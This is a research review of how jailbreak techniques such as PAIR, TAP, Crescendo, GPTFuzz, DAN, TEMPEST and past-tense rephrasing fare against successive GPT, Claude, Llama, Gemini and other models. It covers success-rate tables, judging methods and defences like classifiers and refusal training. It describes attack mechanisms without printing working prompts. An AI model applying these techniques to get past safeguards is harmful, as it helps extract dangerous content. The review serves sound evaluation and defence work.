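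Takemoto published the technique after all three snapshots were out, so OpenAI had no chance to patch it in any of them. The old prompts, however, had been circulating on public websites for months. The experiment shows that whatever OpenAI did about well-known prompts did not affect a different attack, which is a weaker result than showing that a technique survives attempts to stop it.

Each snapshot reworded the questions used to attack it, so the attacker changed along with the target. A newer snapshot might have been better at both refusing and rewording, leaving the success rate unchanged. The choice of rewording model matters, since success against GPT-3.5 dropped from 81.0% to 65.1% when Gemini Pro did the rewording.

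### The same pattern at OpenAI, and a different one at Anthropic

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a wider comparison. In the system it describes, one model writes attacks and another scores the answers. A third model compares weaker and stronger attempts and describes what made the difference. The system stores these descriptions as strategies and uses them to write new attacks.

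They used HarmBench, which has a specially trained classifier as its judge, to compare it with older attacks. One was a set of fixed prompts written by people. Another was PAIR, in which an attacking model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt.

| Model | Request alone | Fixed human prompts | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 21.3% | 24.5% | 46.8% | 93.6% |
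| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 33.0% | 2.8% | 35.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21.0% | 11.3% | 39.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.3% | 2.6% | 33.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude 1 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude 2 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

The first two rows, which use different requests and a different judge, support Shen and colleagues' account of GPT-3.5. Between June and November the model became more willing to answer harmful requests sent alone, yet the fixed prompts almost stopped working, so the model had probably learned to recognise such prompts.

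In November, PAIR still succeeded on 35.0% of requests to GPT-3.5, but sending the request alone succeeded on 33.0%, so PAIR added only two percentage points.

On Claude, the freshly written attacks failed too. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 14.5% on Claude 1 to 1.6% on Claude 2.1, slightly below the rate for requests sent alone, even though it had up to 150 attempts per request and had practiced on the benchmark. This is the clearest evidence from these early models that new wording does not always make an attack work again. Claude may have become more inclined to refuse anything suspicious, a tendency Wei and colleagues had noticed in an earlier version, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic stopped each technique separately.

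### A test every two weeks

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attacks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later published as *JailbreakRadar*, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, the success rates of every attack except PAIR declined after 16 February 2024. Human-written prompts and most attacks that disguise the request by encoding or translation largely stopped working. PAIR stayed relatively stable, as did TAP, which resembles PAIR but pursues several lines of attack at once, and GPTFuzz, which randomly changes human-written templates. On GPT-4, success rates hardly changed, apart from minor declines for one human-written prompt and one encoding attack.

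The results differed between the two models because only GPT-3.5 changed. Developers usually request a model by a general name, which the company can point at a new snapshot. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the name "GPT-3.5" from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024, while "GPT-4" pointed to the June 2023 snapshot throughout. The steady results on GPT-4 therefore don't show whether attacks survive a change of snapshot.

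For GPT-3.5, the fortnightly tests in effect compare only two snapshots. They skip the November 2023 snapshot, on which Shen and colleagues had already found that popular prompts failed. The February drop may reflect the same fix, detected three months later because the model name the researchers used had still pointed to the older snapshot.

PAIR's steadiness may not come from new wording. Chu and colleagues describe PAIR as writing its prompts against the target, but they do not say whether they generated new prompts for each fortnightly test or reused the first set. If they reused the first set, the result would mean that those same prompts kept working, which is nearly the opposite conclusion.

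Their main experiment is clearer on this point because they generated new prompts for each target whenever the method allowed it. The targets included three successive small Llama models from Meta.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Three popular human-written prompts | 13% to 20% | 0% to 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
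| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |

The human-written prompts already did worse than the plain question on Llama 2 and failed almost completely on its successors. PAIR and TAP kept working, but on Llama 3.1 they beat the plain question by only two to four points, after up to 50 modifications per question. Chouldechova and colleagues later got a much higher rate on the same Llama 2 model just by repeating what appear to be the same plain questions. At least on these models, PAIR and TAP may have kept working mostly because they make many attempts at each question.

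PAIR is a method of searching for prompts, and its attacking model can use role play on one target and a false justification on the next. If PAIR works equally well on an earlier and a later model, that shows the search method has lasted, but not that any single idea worked on both.

### Eleven methods on twelve models

*JailMeter*, published in July 2026, tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success generally fell with newer models, most clearly within each family. The methods included PAIR, Crescendo and the past-tense attack, so a reader might take this as evidence that techniques become less effective over time.

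That depends on whether the researchers wrote new attacks for each model. They seem to have generated the attacks once and sent the same ones to every model. They built 660 attack texts by applying the 11 methods to 60 harmful questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini whenever a method needed a model to attack or to help with the writing. When they describe the 12-model test, they refer back to this set and don't mention writing any more attacks.

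If so, this was a replay test, and the results measure specific prompts labeled by technique, not the techniques themselves. The distinction matters most for methods that depend on the target's replies, such as Crescendo, whose messages Russinovich and colleagues had found less effective when reused on another model. A low score for "Crescendo" on a new GPT model may show only that the attacker's messages from an old conversation don't fit the new model's replies.

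Differences between the tested models and the original target could also produce part of the trend. A text tuned on Llama 2 should do best on Llama 2 and similar models, and later Llama models may be less similar. This explanation works less well for the GPT family, where texts tuned on GPT-4o mini should do best on models close to it and worse on both older and newer ones.

#### What the stricter judge changes

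*JailMeter*'s main contribution is its judge. Many jailbreaks produce long answers full of code, story or disclaimers. The judge cuts an answer down to the parts relevant to the original question, then counts a success only if those parts answer it completely. In the 12-model test, the researchers used a smaller model trained to imitate this process. The smaller model agreed with human labels on about 95% of a test set.

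Under this rule, several methods scored far below their originally reported rates. The researchers attribute much of the difference to methods that restate or break up the request. After enough rewording, the target may answer a question that is no longer the harmful one, and a lenient judge counts that answer as a success.

They also tested the judging method of Chu and colleagues on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after removing obvious refusals. Human labellers had accepted 73 of these as complete answers. The reported accuracy figures imply that the older method accepted about 305. Chu and colleagues had found that their judge agreed with human labels almost 95% of the time, so the two groups presumably gave their labellers different criteria. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because it used GPT-4o mini as the judge, whereas Chu and colleagues had used GPT-4.

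A stricter judge lowers the success rate on old and new models alike, so a high rate from a 2023 paper and a low one from a 2026 paper do not show that models have improved. The 12-model test used the same judge throughout, so a change of judge cannot explain its downward trend.

A fixed scoring guide can give different results when a different model applies it. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 to run StrongREJECT, an older judging method that requires answers to be specific and convincing, it did not correctly identify any successes. A tester who upgrades the judge and the target together could therefore record an attack as no longer working even if the target's behaviour had not changed.

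Lenient judging is a particular worry for Takemoto's result. Takemoto acknowledges that repeated rewording can change a question's meaning, whereas a fixed prompt contains the original question word for word. The steady 80% is therefore more likely to include empty successes than the declining figures for fixed prompts. This may explain some of the gap, but a great deal of drift would be needed to explain the difference between 80.0% and 8.0% on the plainly harmful requests.

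#### Are newer models always harder to break?

Other researchers have not found such a steady improvement. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), since extended to later models, tried PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gradually became more robust overall, but upgrades to Llama and Qwen often brought no improvement. The Llama 3 models did much worse across all the study's tasks, some of which tested for errors unrelated to jailbreaks.

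It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues tested the same prompts on every version of the target or wrote new ones for each. In their overview, they describe writing attack prompts with one model and then sending them to each version. But in their descriptions of the individual methods, the attacking model uses the target's replies, which would require new prompts for each version.

How Llama 3 compares with Llama 2 depends on the attack, and a test that only replayed old prompts would have made Llama 3 look like a large improvement. Llama 3 almost completely resisted the fixed prompts in Chu and colleagues' experiment, but it was about as vulnerable as Llama 2 to PAIR and TAP. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more often on the newer model, on 60.5% of requests to Llama 3 8B compared with 36.6% for Llama 2 7B.

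### Do collections of techniques transfer?

A frozen collection of techniques is a better test than PAIR, which can use different techniques on each target. Liu and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo against Llama 2 7B until it had stored 21 strategies, then stopped it from adding more. They used this frozen library against other targets, with several different models writing the prompts.

| Target | Llama 2 7B writes the attacks | Llama 3 70B writes the attacks |
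|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 33.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 33.4% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 41.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 64.4% |

The strategies transferred well. With the original attacker, they worked better on every other target than on the model that had produced them. But replacing the attacker while keeping the same library raised success by 16 to 20 percentage points on the last four targets. A good part of the success evidently comes from having a capable attacking model. How much the 21 strategies contributed is unclear, because the table includes no run in which the attacker had no library.

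*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison, for a similar system of the same name. The system's library separates strategies that worked from those that looked promising and those that failed. Across five targets, the full system succeeded on 71.9% of requests on average. When it could not look up stored strategies and had to come up with its own, it succeeded on 48.5%, about two-thirds as many. The library helped particularly against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where success fell from 36.0% to 17.5% without it.

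Those ideas may not have been new. A language model's training data from the internet probably includes descriptions of role play and many other jailbreak techniques, so an attacker without a library can still draw on them. The experiment separates the effect of the stored strategies from the attacker's general ability, but it can't separate that ability from techniques the attacker learned in training.

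The choice of attacker model mattered for ASTRA too. With a frozen library, success against Llama 3 8B ranged from 32.5% to 54.5% depending on which of five models wrote the attacks. If a tester used a 2023 attacker model on 2023 targets and a 2025 attacker model on 2025 targets, the better attacker could hide a real improvement in the defences. Keeping the old attacker model could make the defences look stronger than they are, since real attackers will use the better one. A thorough test would run both attacker models on both sets of targets.

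Transfer between models of the same period also doesn't show that a technique will keep working on later models. A technique may work on models from five companies because none of them has heard of it yet. The library of 21 strategies did transfer from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3, but Meta had released Llama 3 before Liu and colleagues published the library, so, as with Takemoto's rewording, the developer had not had a chance to respond.

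The ASTRA experiments with older attacks come closer to testing whether attacks keep working on later models, because researchers had published those attacks in 2023. Each method had ten attempts per request, and the targets included pairs of successive models from OpenAI and Google.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 16.0% | 3.0% | 78.3% | 3.5% |
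| PAIR | 38.8% | 33.0% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 41.0% | 36.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| ASTRA | 93.8% | 91.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |

GPTFuzz had held up on GPT-3.5 in early 2024, but its success rate collapsed on the newer model in each pair. Because it alters old templates rather than reusing them unchanged, the newer models must have learned to refuse more than a list of exact strings, which counts against the simplest version of the surface-fix explanation. The success rates of PAIR and TAP, which write prompts from scratch, fell by only a few points on OpenAI's models and by roughly a third to two-fifths on Google's.

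Some of the losses could come from a general rise in refusals rather than from defenses aimed at PAIR or TAP in particular, and the table can't rule this out because it has no results for requests sent alone. A stronger test would be to report a technique to a developer and then run it again, with the same attacker, on the developer's next model. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) did something close to this with its own attack and found it much weaker on a later OpenAI model but still partly effective.

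## How attack techniques fare against models of 2025 and 2026

A claim that a technique still works on a newer model can mean that it works as well as before, less often, or only after many more attempts. The last two are easy to confuse, because a 10% success rate could mean that every request has a 10% chance on each try, or that a tenth of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating each attack, but many studies of recent models report only a single success rate.

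### Crescendo on 21 models

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Crescendo, Microsoft's 2024 multi-turn attack, on 21 models, using the same 159 harmful requests, attack budget and judge for each. The attacking model wrote each message in response to the target's replies, so this was a regeneration test.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 78.6% | GPT-5: 25.2% |
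| Alibaba | Qwen 3 30B: 74.2% | Qwen 3.5 Plus: 36.5% |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B: 68.6% | Llama 4 Maverick: 63.5% |

Crescendo works almost as well on Meta's later model as on its earlier one, but much less often on OpenAI's and Alibaba's later models. In the OpenAI and Alibaba pairs, only the later model ran with reasoning on, which may explain part of the drop. Reasoning alone did not stop the attack, which succeeded on 62.9% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 64.8% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which also used reasoning. The lowest success rate was 21.4%, on Claude Haiku 4.5. Results for the commercial models may also reflect filters that the companies run around them.

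Newer attacks are not always more effective. X-Teaming, a 2025 method in which several models plan and carry out the attack, succeeded on 3.1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the older Crescendo succeeded on 30.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a technique's success rate depends on the rules of the test. Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method from 2024, succeeded on 81.1% of requests to GPT-5 with its original budget and judge. The rate fell to 45.9% with at most ten exchanges per request, and to 11.3% when three judges all had to agree. Crescendo went from 24.1% to 24.8% and then 18.3% under the same changes. Crescendo was therefore the greater threat to GPT-5 under the three-judge rule, although Chain of Attack had scored far higher when each method was tested by its own rules.

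*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) reports results for the Crescendo technique and the old DAN text on 12 tasks. On four models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families, DAN failed every time, while Crescendo succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. On each of three Gemini models, DAN worked on two or three tasks and Crescendo on four to six. With so few tasks the exact rates mean little, but DAN's complete failure on the OpenAI models agrees with what Wu and colleagues found in custom GPTs. Its partial success on Gemini suggests that even a famous text can keep working longer on one developer's models than on another's.

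### Cisco's fifteen closed models

For their May 2026 report, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows results for eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
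|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally resistant to single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, so a technique could seem much less effective when only a setting had changed.

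Amazon's three Nova models were easier to break with single prompts than with conversations. Conley and Chang offer no explanation, but this may be because the two tests used different requests. The single prompts included many requests for profanity and specialised advice, which a model might grant without much pressure. If so, the difference between the columns for every model in the table reflects the choice of requests as well as the effect of conversation.

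Cisco's own summary of the report calls multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". The results partly support this, since no model scored zero. But the highest rate was eleven times the lowest, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

Conley and Chang also divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Incremental escalation, the strategy that matches Crescendo, had the lowest average success rate, at 20.04%, and role play had the highest, at 29.89%. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points, eight to nine times the gap between the highest and lowest strategy averages. Whether a technique still works in 2026 therefore depends mostly on the model.

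Cisco's 20.04% does not show a decline from the rates that Microsoft originally reported for Crescendo, because Cisco wrote its own escalating conversations, chose its own requests and averaged over different models. Its results broadly agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who also found Gemini 3 Pro far more vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Conley and Chang tested each model once, so they cannot show whether any model was getting stronger or weaker. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. The 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the report's margins of error are probably too narrow. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process and did not recheck them.

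Cisco sells protection for AI systems, and its summary mentions the company's product after concluding that security has to move outside the model. Conley and Chang do publish the results that least support that conclusion, which are the low multi-turn attack success rates for several Claude models, the smaller GPT-5.4 models and Nova 2 Lite.

### Four kinds of attack on three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, provides a closer look at one developer. Nicola Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, which also built the attack software. The study first appeared in June 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The latest version adds the newer Fable 5.1 and uses a panel of five judging models from different companies, at least four of which have to agree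 that an answer is harmful. (An earlier panel had three judges, one of which approved nearly everything, so figures from the older version are not comparable.)

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack published by other researchers. Two, PAIR and TAP, adapt to the model's replies. Persuasion rewrites the request once, using devices such as an appeal to authority, without seeing any reply. The fourth kind, fixed transformations, includes encodings, split requests and a DAN-style persona.

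| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

(The PAIR tests covered only some of the topics, and fewer of them for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.)

The fixed transformations almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. TAP did far better, but it used several rounds of prompts per request. Persuasion is a fairer comparison because it involves no feedback or search. It succeeded about 18 times as often as the fixed transformations on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5, so new wording helped even without extra rounds. But some of the failed transformations, such as encoding, are general techniques rather than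 particular texts, so these models seem to have learned to resist more than a list of known prompts.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust, except when one or two judges were enough to count an attack as successful, when Opus 4.8 was. Fable 5 was the most robust under every judging rule. Opus 4.8 was weakest on some technical requests, such as phishing and ransomware, and Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation.

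The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious problem, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer Qwen model, and a better attacker may account for part of the increase. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success by a similar factor for every kind of attack, and cites a gap of "exactly zero" for TAP among attempts that the models answered. But the study's table gives those rates as 9.74% and 12.07%. There is also little reason to expect an even effect, since persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. A stronger argument is that TAP's success on child-safety requests fell by about half, which a better attacker would not cause. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size, and says that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question.

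Fable 5 returned an empty response to 43.9% of attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8 and 23.6% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew an answer, TAP succeeded at nearly the same rate on Opus 4.8 (10.13%) and Fable 5 (9.74%). Much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came from not answering. Empty responses give an attacker nothing, but a developer could lose this protection by later making the model more willing to answer. The gap remained for persuasion, which succeeded in 3.07% of answered attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.69% on Fable 5 and 9.50% on Fable 5.1. These comparisons are rough because the three models answered different sets of prompts.

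### A 2025 method on mostly open models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) applied TEMPEST, a multi-turn method from earlier that year, to ten models, most of them downloadable. TEMPEST runs up to six conversations at once and drops the unpromising ones. It uses seven familiar ideas, including role play, academic framing and gradual escalation. Its inventors had reported success on 97% to 100% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

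Young tried 100 harmful requests on each of ten models. The attack succeeded on at least 96% of requests for six models, about the same rate as for the original targets, and on 42% to 78% for the other four. The average number of messages the program sent per request is a rough measure of effort, shown here for six of the ten models.

| Model | Requests that succeeded | Messages to the model per request |
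|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 80.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

The attack succeeded at almost the same rate against Mistral Large 3 and GLM-4.6, but took about 20 times as many messages against GLM-4.6. It also worked on most requests to gpt-oss-20b, but took about 80 messages for each. Young puts the largest difference between models at 27-fold, counting calls to the target, attacking and judging models. Counting only messages to the target, the difference is about 70-fold.

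Young attributes the difference between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking to reasoning, which fits Conley and Chang's results for Grok. However, Moonshot released the two as separate models, so their training may also differ. The program also sent Kimi K2 Thinking far fewer messages than gpt-oss-20b, even though it failed more often against Kimi K2 Thinking. The program may have stopped too early, in which case an attacker who kept trying would succeed more than 42% of the time.

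The rates are probably somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the answers, and was also one of the ten targets. Young checked 500 conversations with a second judge, Llama Guard 3. Only DeepSeek called 74 of them harmful, and only Llama Guard called another 32 harmful, so DeepSeek's rate was about eight percentage points higher. This bias makes the attack look more successful, although Young describes it as conservative.

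A high multi-turn success rate may mean that the attacker's opening message was good enough, or that the attacker had several chances, without any gradual escalation. Every successful attack on Mistral Large 3 needed only one message. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small test of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with five conversations per model, three of the four successes came in the first round.

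### What more attempts achieve

*CoFiBreak* (2026), which uses Crescendo as a baseline for a newer attack, has the best evidence on how repeated attempts fare against a recent commercial model. Crescendo succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 10.7% of requests with one attempt and 40.9% with ten. If every attempt had the same independent 10.7% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 68% of requests. If the same requests always succeeded and the rest always failed, the rate would have stayed at 10.7%. The actual rate is between these two, so repeating the attack helps a lot on some requests and little or not at all on others.

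On this evidence, Crescendo has weakened both per run and over ten runs. Russinovich and colleagues averaged 56.2% success per run on GPT-4 and broke 98% of tasks at least once in ten runs, although they used different requests and a different judge. An attacker now needs more attempts to succeed even once against Opus 4.6, which still refuses most requests after ten attempts.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark for the security of AI agents, isolates the effect of extra attempts. The attacker learns from earlier replies, but the target treats each message as a new conversation, so the attacker cannot build up to a request gradually. Success rates rose from 0% to 1% on the first message to 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 8.3% and GPT-5.4 at 11.1%. Even without learning, an attacker with a 1% chance per try would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in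 15 independent tries. Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the increase, at least for models with first-message success rates near 1%.

Davies describes the same trend in *State of Jailbreaks*, based on the work of expert testers. Their attacks still succeeded on every frontier model they tried but took much more effort.

### Public techniques on the flagships of July 2026

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested a much wider range of ideas in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They usually rewrote these instead of copying the published texts, which they expected developers to have patched. They write that "what transfers is the underlying mechanism", but this was an assumption, since they report no comparison with the original texts.

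They randomly combined the building blocks into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats. They used the random search to estimate what an attacker with their software would spend to find one universal attack.

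| Model | Universal attacks, random search | Universal attacks, expert's choice | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | None | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | Over $14,000 |

The last figure, from FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a lower bound because nobody knows whether the search would ever have succeeded. The security company F5 (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when it added them that summer.

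A technique can still succeed on some requests to a model with zero universal attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 also had none in FAR.AI's tests, yet TAP succeeded on 8.52% of Franco's requests to it, far short of the 75% threshold for a universal attack. That threshold is also stricter than it looks, because the automatic judge missed 23.6% of real successes in a check against human labels. If it missed the same share for every attack, one that truly worked on all requests would score only about 76%. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including TAP and Crescendo, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

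FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal attacks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, but none of them were universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI seems to have made it harder to get answers about biological threats without stopping the techniques themselves, since attacks built from the same ideas still worked on other subjects.

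## Whether a fix can stop a whole technique

Whether developers can build a fix that stops a whole class of jailbreaks depends largely on what the fix recognises and how many harmless requests it blocks. xAI's fix for Grok 4.5 seems to protect only one subject.

### What each kind of fix recognises

The simplest fix is a text pattern, a rule that matches certain characters, sometimes with some variation allowed. It takes little compute and is predictable, but it misses any wording its author did not anticipate. An input classifier learns from examples, so it may also catch rewordings. Depending on the examples, it may learn to recognize the surface features of a known attack, the dangerous subject, or some of each.

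In further refusal training, the developer adds attacks paired with refusals to the main model's training data and hopes that the model generalises from them. Output screening checks the answer, so a persona or a long escalation should not affect the screening unless the answer also comes out in an unusual form. Finally, a developer can remove an input channel, so that the service no longer accepts that kind of input from anyone, which requires no judgement about which uses are attacks.

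| Fix | What it reacts to | What may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Particular strings | Different wording |
| Input classifier | Learned features of the user's messages | Messages unlike its training examples |
| Further refusal training | Whatever the model generalises from the new examples | Forms of request that the examples did not cover |
| Output screening | The content of the answer | An answer in disguise |
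| Removed input channel | Every use of the channel, harmless or not | The same model on a service that still has the channel |

Companies usually combine several of these. OpenAI describes its own approach as trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to detect and disrupt misuse. A technique may therefore still work on a model but fail on the finished product. When a researcher claimed in 2026 to have bypassed Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that its classifiers are separate from the model and keep working even if someone overcomes the model's refusals. (Anthropic also said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.)

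### Learning a technique from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested class-level fixes most directly in *Rapid Response*, a study partly from Anthropic. They doubted that any defence could stop every jailbreak in advance, so they tested how well a developer could block a technique after seeing it once.

The researchers used six techniques: Skeleton Key, Crescendo, PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, encodings, and an attack that hides the request inside another task. They targeted GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta. For each technique, they took one successful attack and had another language model summarise its strategy and write about 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the variants, along with harmless messages, to update the defence.

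The first test of the updated defences applied the same techniques to new harmful requests. The second used versions of each technique that were new to the defences, such as Crescendo with encoded messages or many-shot jailbreaking with more examples.

Of the five defences compared, further training of the input classifier worked best. It cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the same techniques and by 93.6% on the unseen versions. Text patterns, which a language model wrote and revised automatically, cut the rate by more than 93% on the same techniques but did much worse on the unseen versions.

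The text patterns behaved like a surface fix, while the classifier generalised much further from the same attacks and generated variants. A developer who has seen only one example of a technique can therefore block more than its wording, which is evidence against the claim that fixes have to be superficial. Typing errors could weaken OpenAI's 2023 fix for GPT-3.5, but this may have been due more to how OpenAI built the fix than to any limit on what a fix can do.

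Even the best classifier relied partly on familiar features. After the update, the unseen versions kept 6.4% of their earlier success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that the familiar ones kept. The first test was probably easier than "same technique" suggests, because some of the techniques, such as Skeleton Key, consist mostly of fixed text. For those, the test may have been close to putting a new request into a known template, which would help explain why text patterns did so well.

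When the classifier was trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, the average attack success rate over both tests was about 12%. Training it on 1,000 generated variants per technique reduced that to about 1.3%. Many of the variants did not follow the original strategy faithfully, so the method seems to tolerate fairly poor training data.

#### What Rapid Response did not test

The main omission is an attacker who adapts to the new defence. Peng and colleagues chose the unseen versions themselves and seem to have generated all the test attacks before updating the defence. PAIR and Crescendo normally adjust their prompts when the target refuses, but here they could not adjust to the updated system's refusals. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks around it.

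The study also did not measure how often attackers succeed if they keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would need 53 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

The approach also depends on somebody noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it could not stop the answer in time. They point out that this may be too late when a single answer can cause serious harm. The approach is more useful when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the company can respond partway through.

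The researchers found that the best defence only minimally increased refusals of harmless messages, but their test probably understates the increase. The harmless messages came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers had also trained the classifier on messages from that collection. They acknowledge that some of the classifier's good performance may come from learning what WildChat messages look like. Other researchers had also filtered inappropriate content out of the collection, so it contains few of the borderline requests that a classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

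### Teaching a model the form it had missed

Peng and colleagues' best fix changed a separate classifier and left the main model as it was. In their past-tense study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the effect of retraining the model itself.

In their tests of unmodified commercial models, GPT-4o's resistance to an older attack did not carry over to simple past-tense rephrasing. The older attack adds a computer-generated string to each request. Its success rate was 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack's rate rose from 47% to 65% by the same judge. The strings were reused from an attack on a different model, so their success rate could have fallen without OpenAI targeting them.

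A separate filter can have the same weakness. OpenAI's input filters for its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, blocked an average of 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% of those in the past tense.

To fix the problem, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these examples with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the resulting models on 50 other requests, with up to 20 attempts at each.

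| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack succeeded | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The past-tense attack failed on requests that were not in the training data, so the retrained model had learned more than a list of questions. Refusal training had missed past-tense requests because it lacked examples of them, and adding a few hundred was enough to fix this. But asking in the past tense is an unusually narrow technique, and the study reports no test of whether the retrained model also resisted other rephrasings. The future tense was an obvious one to test, since it had worked on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo.

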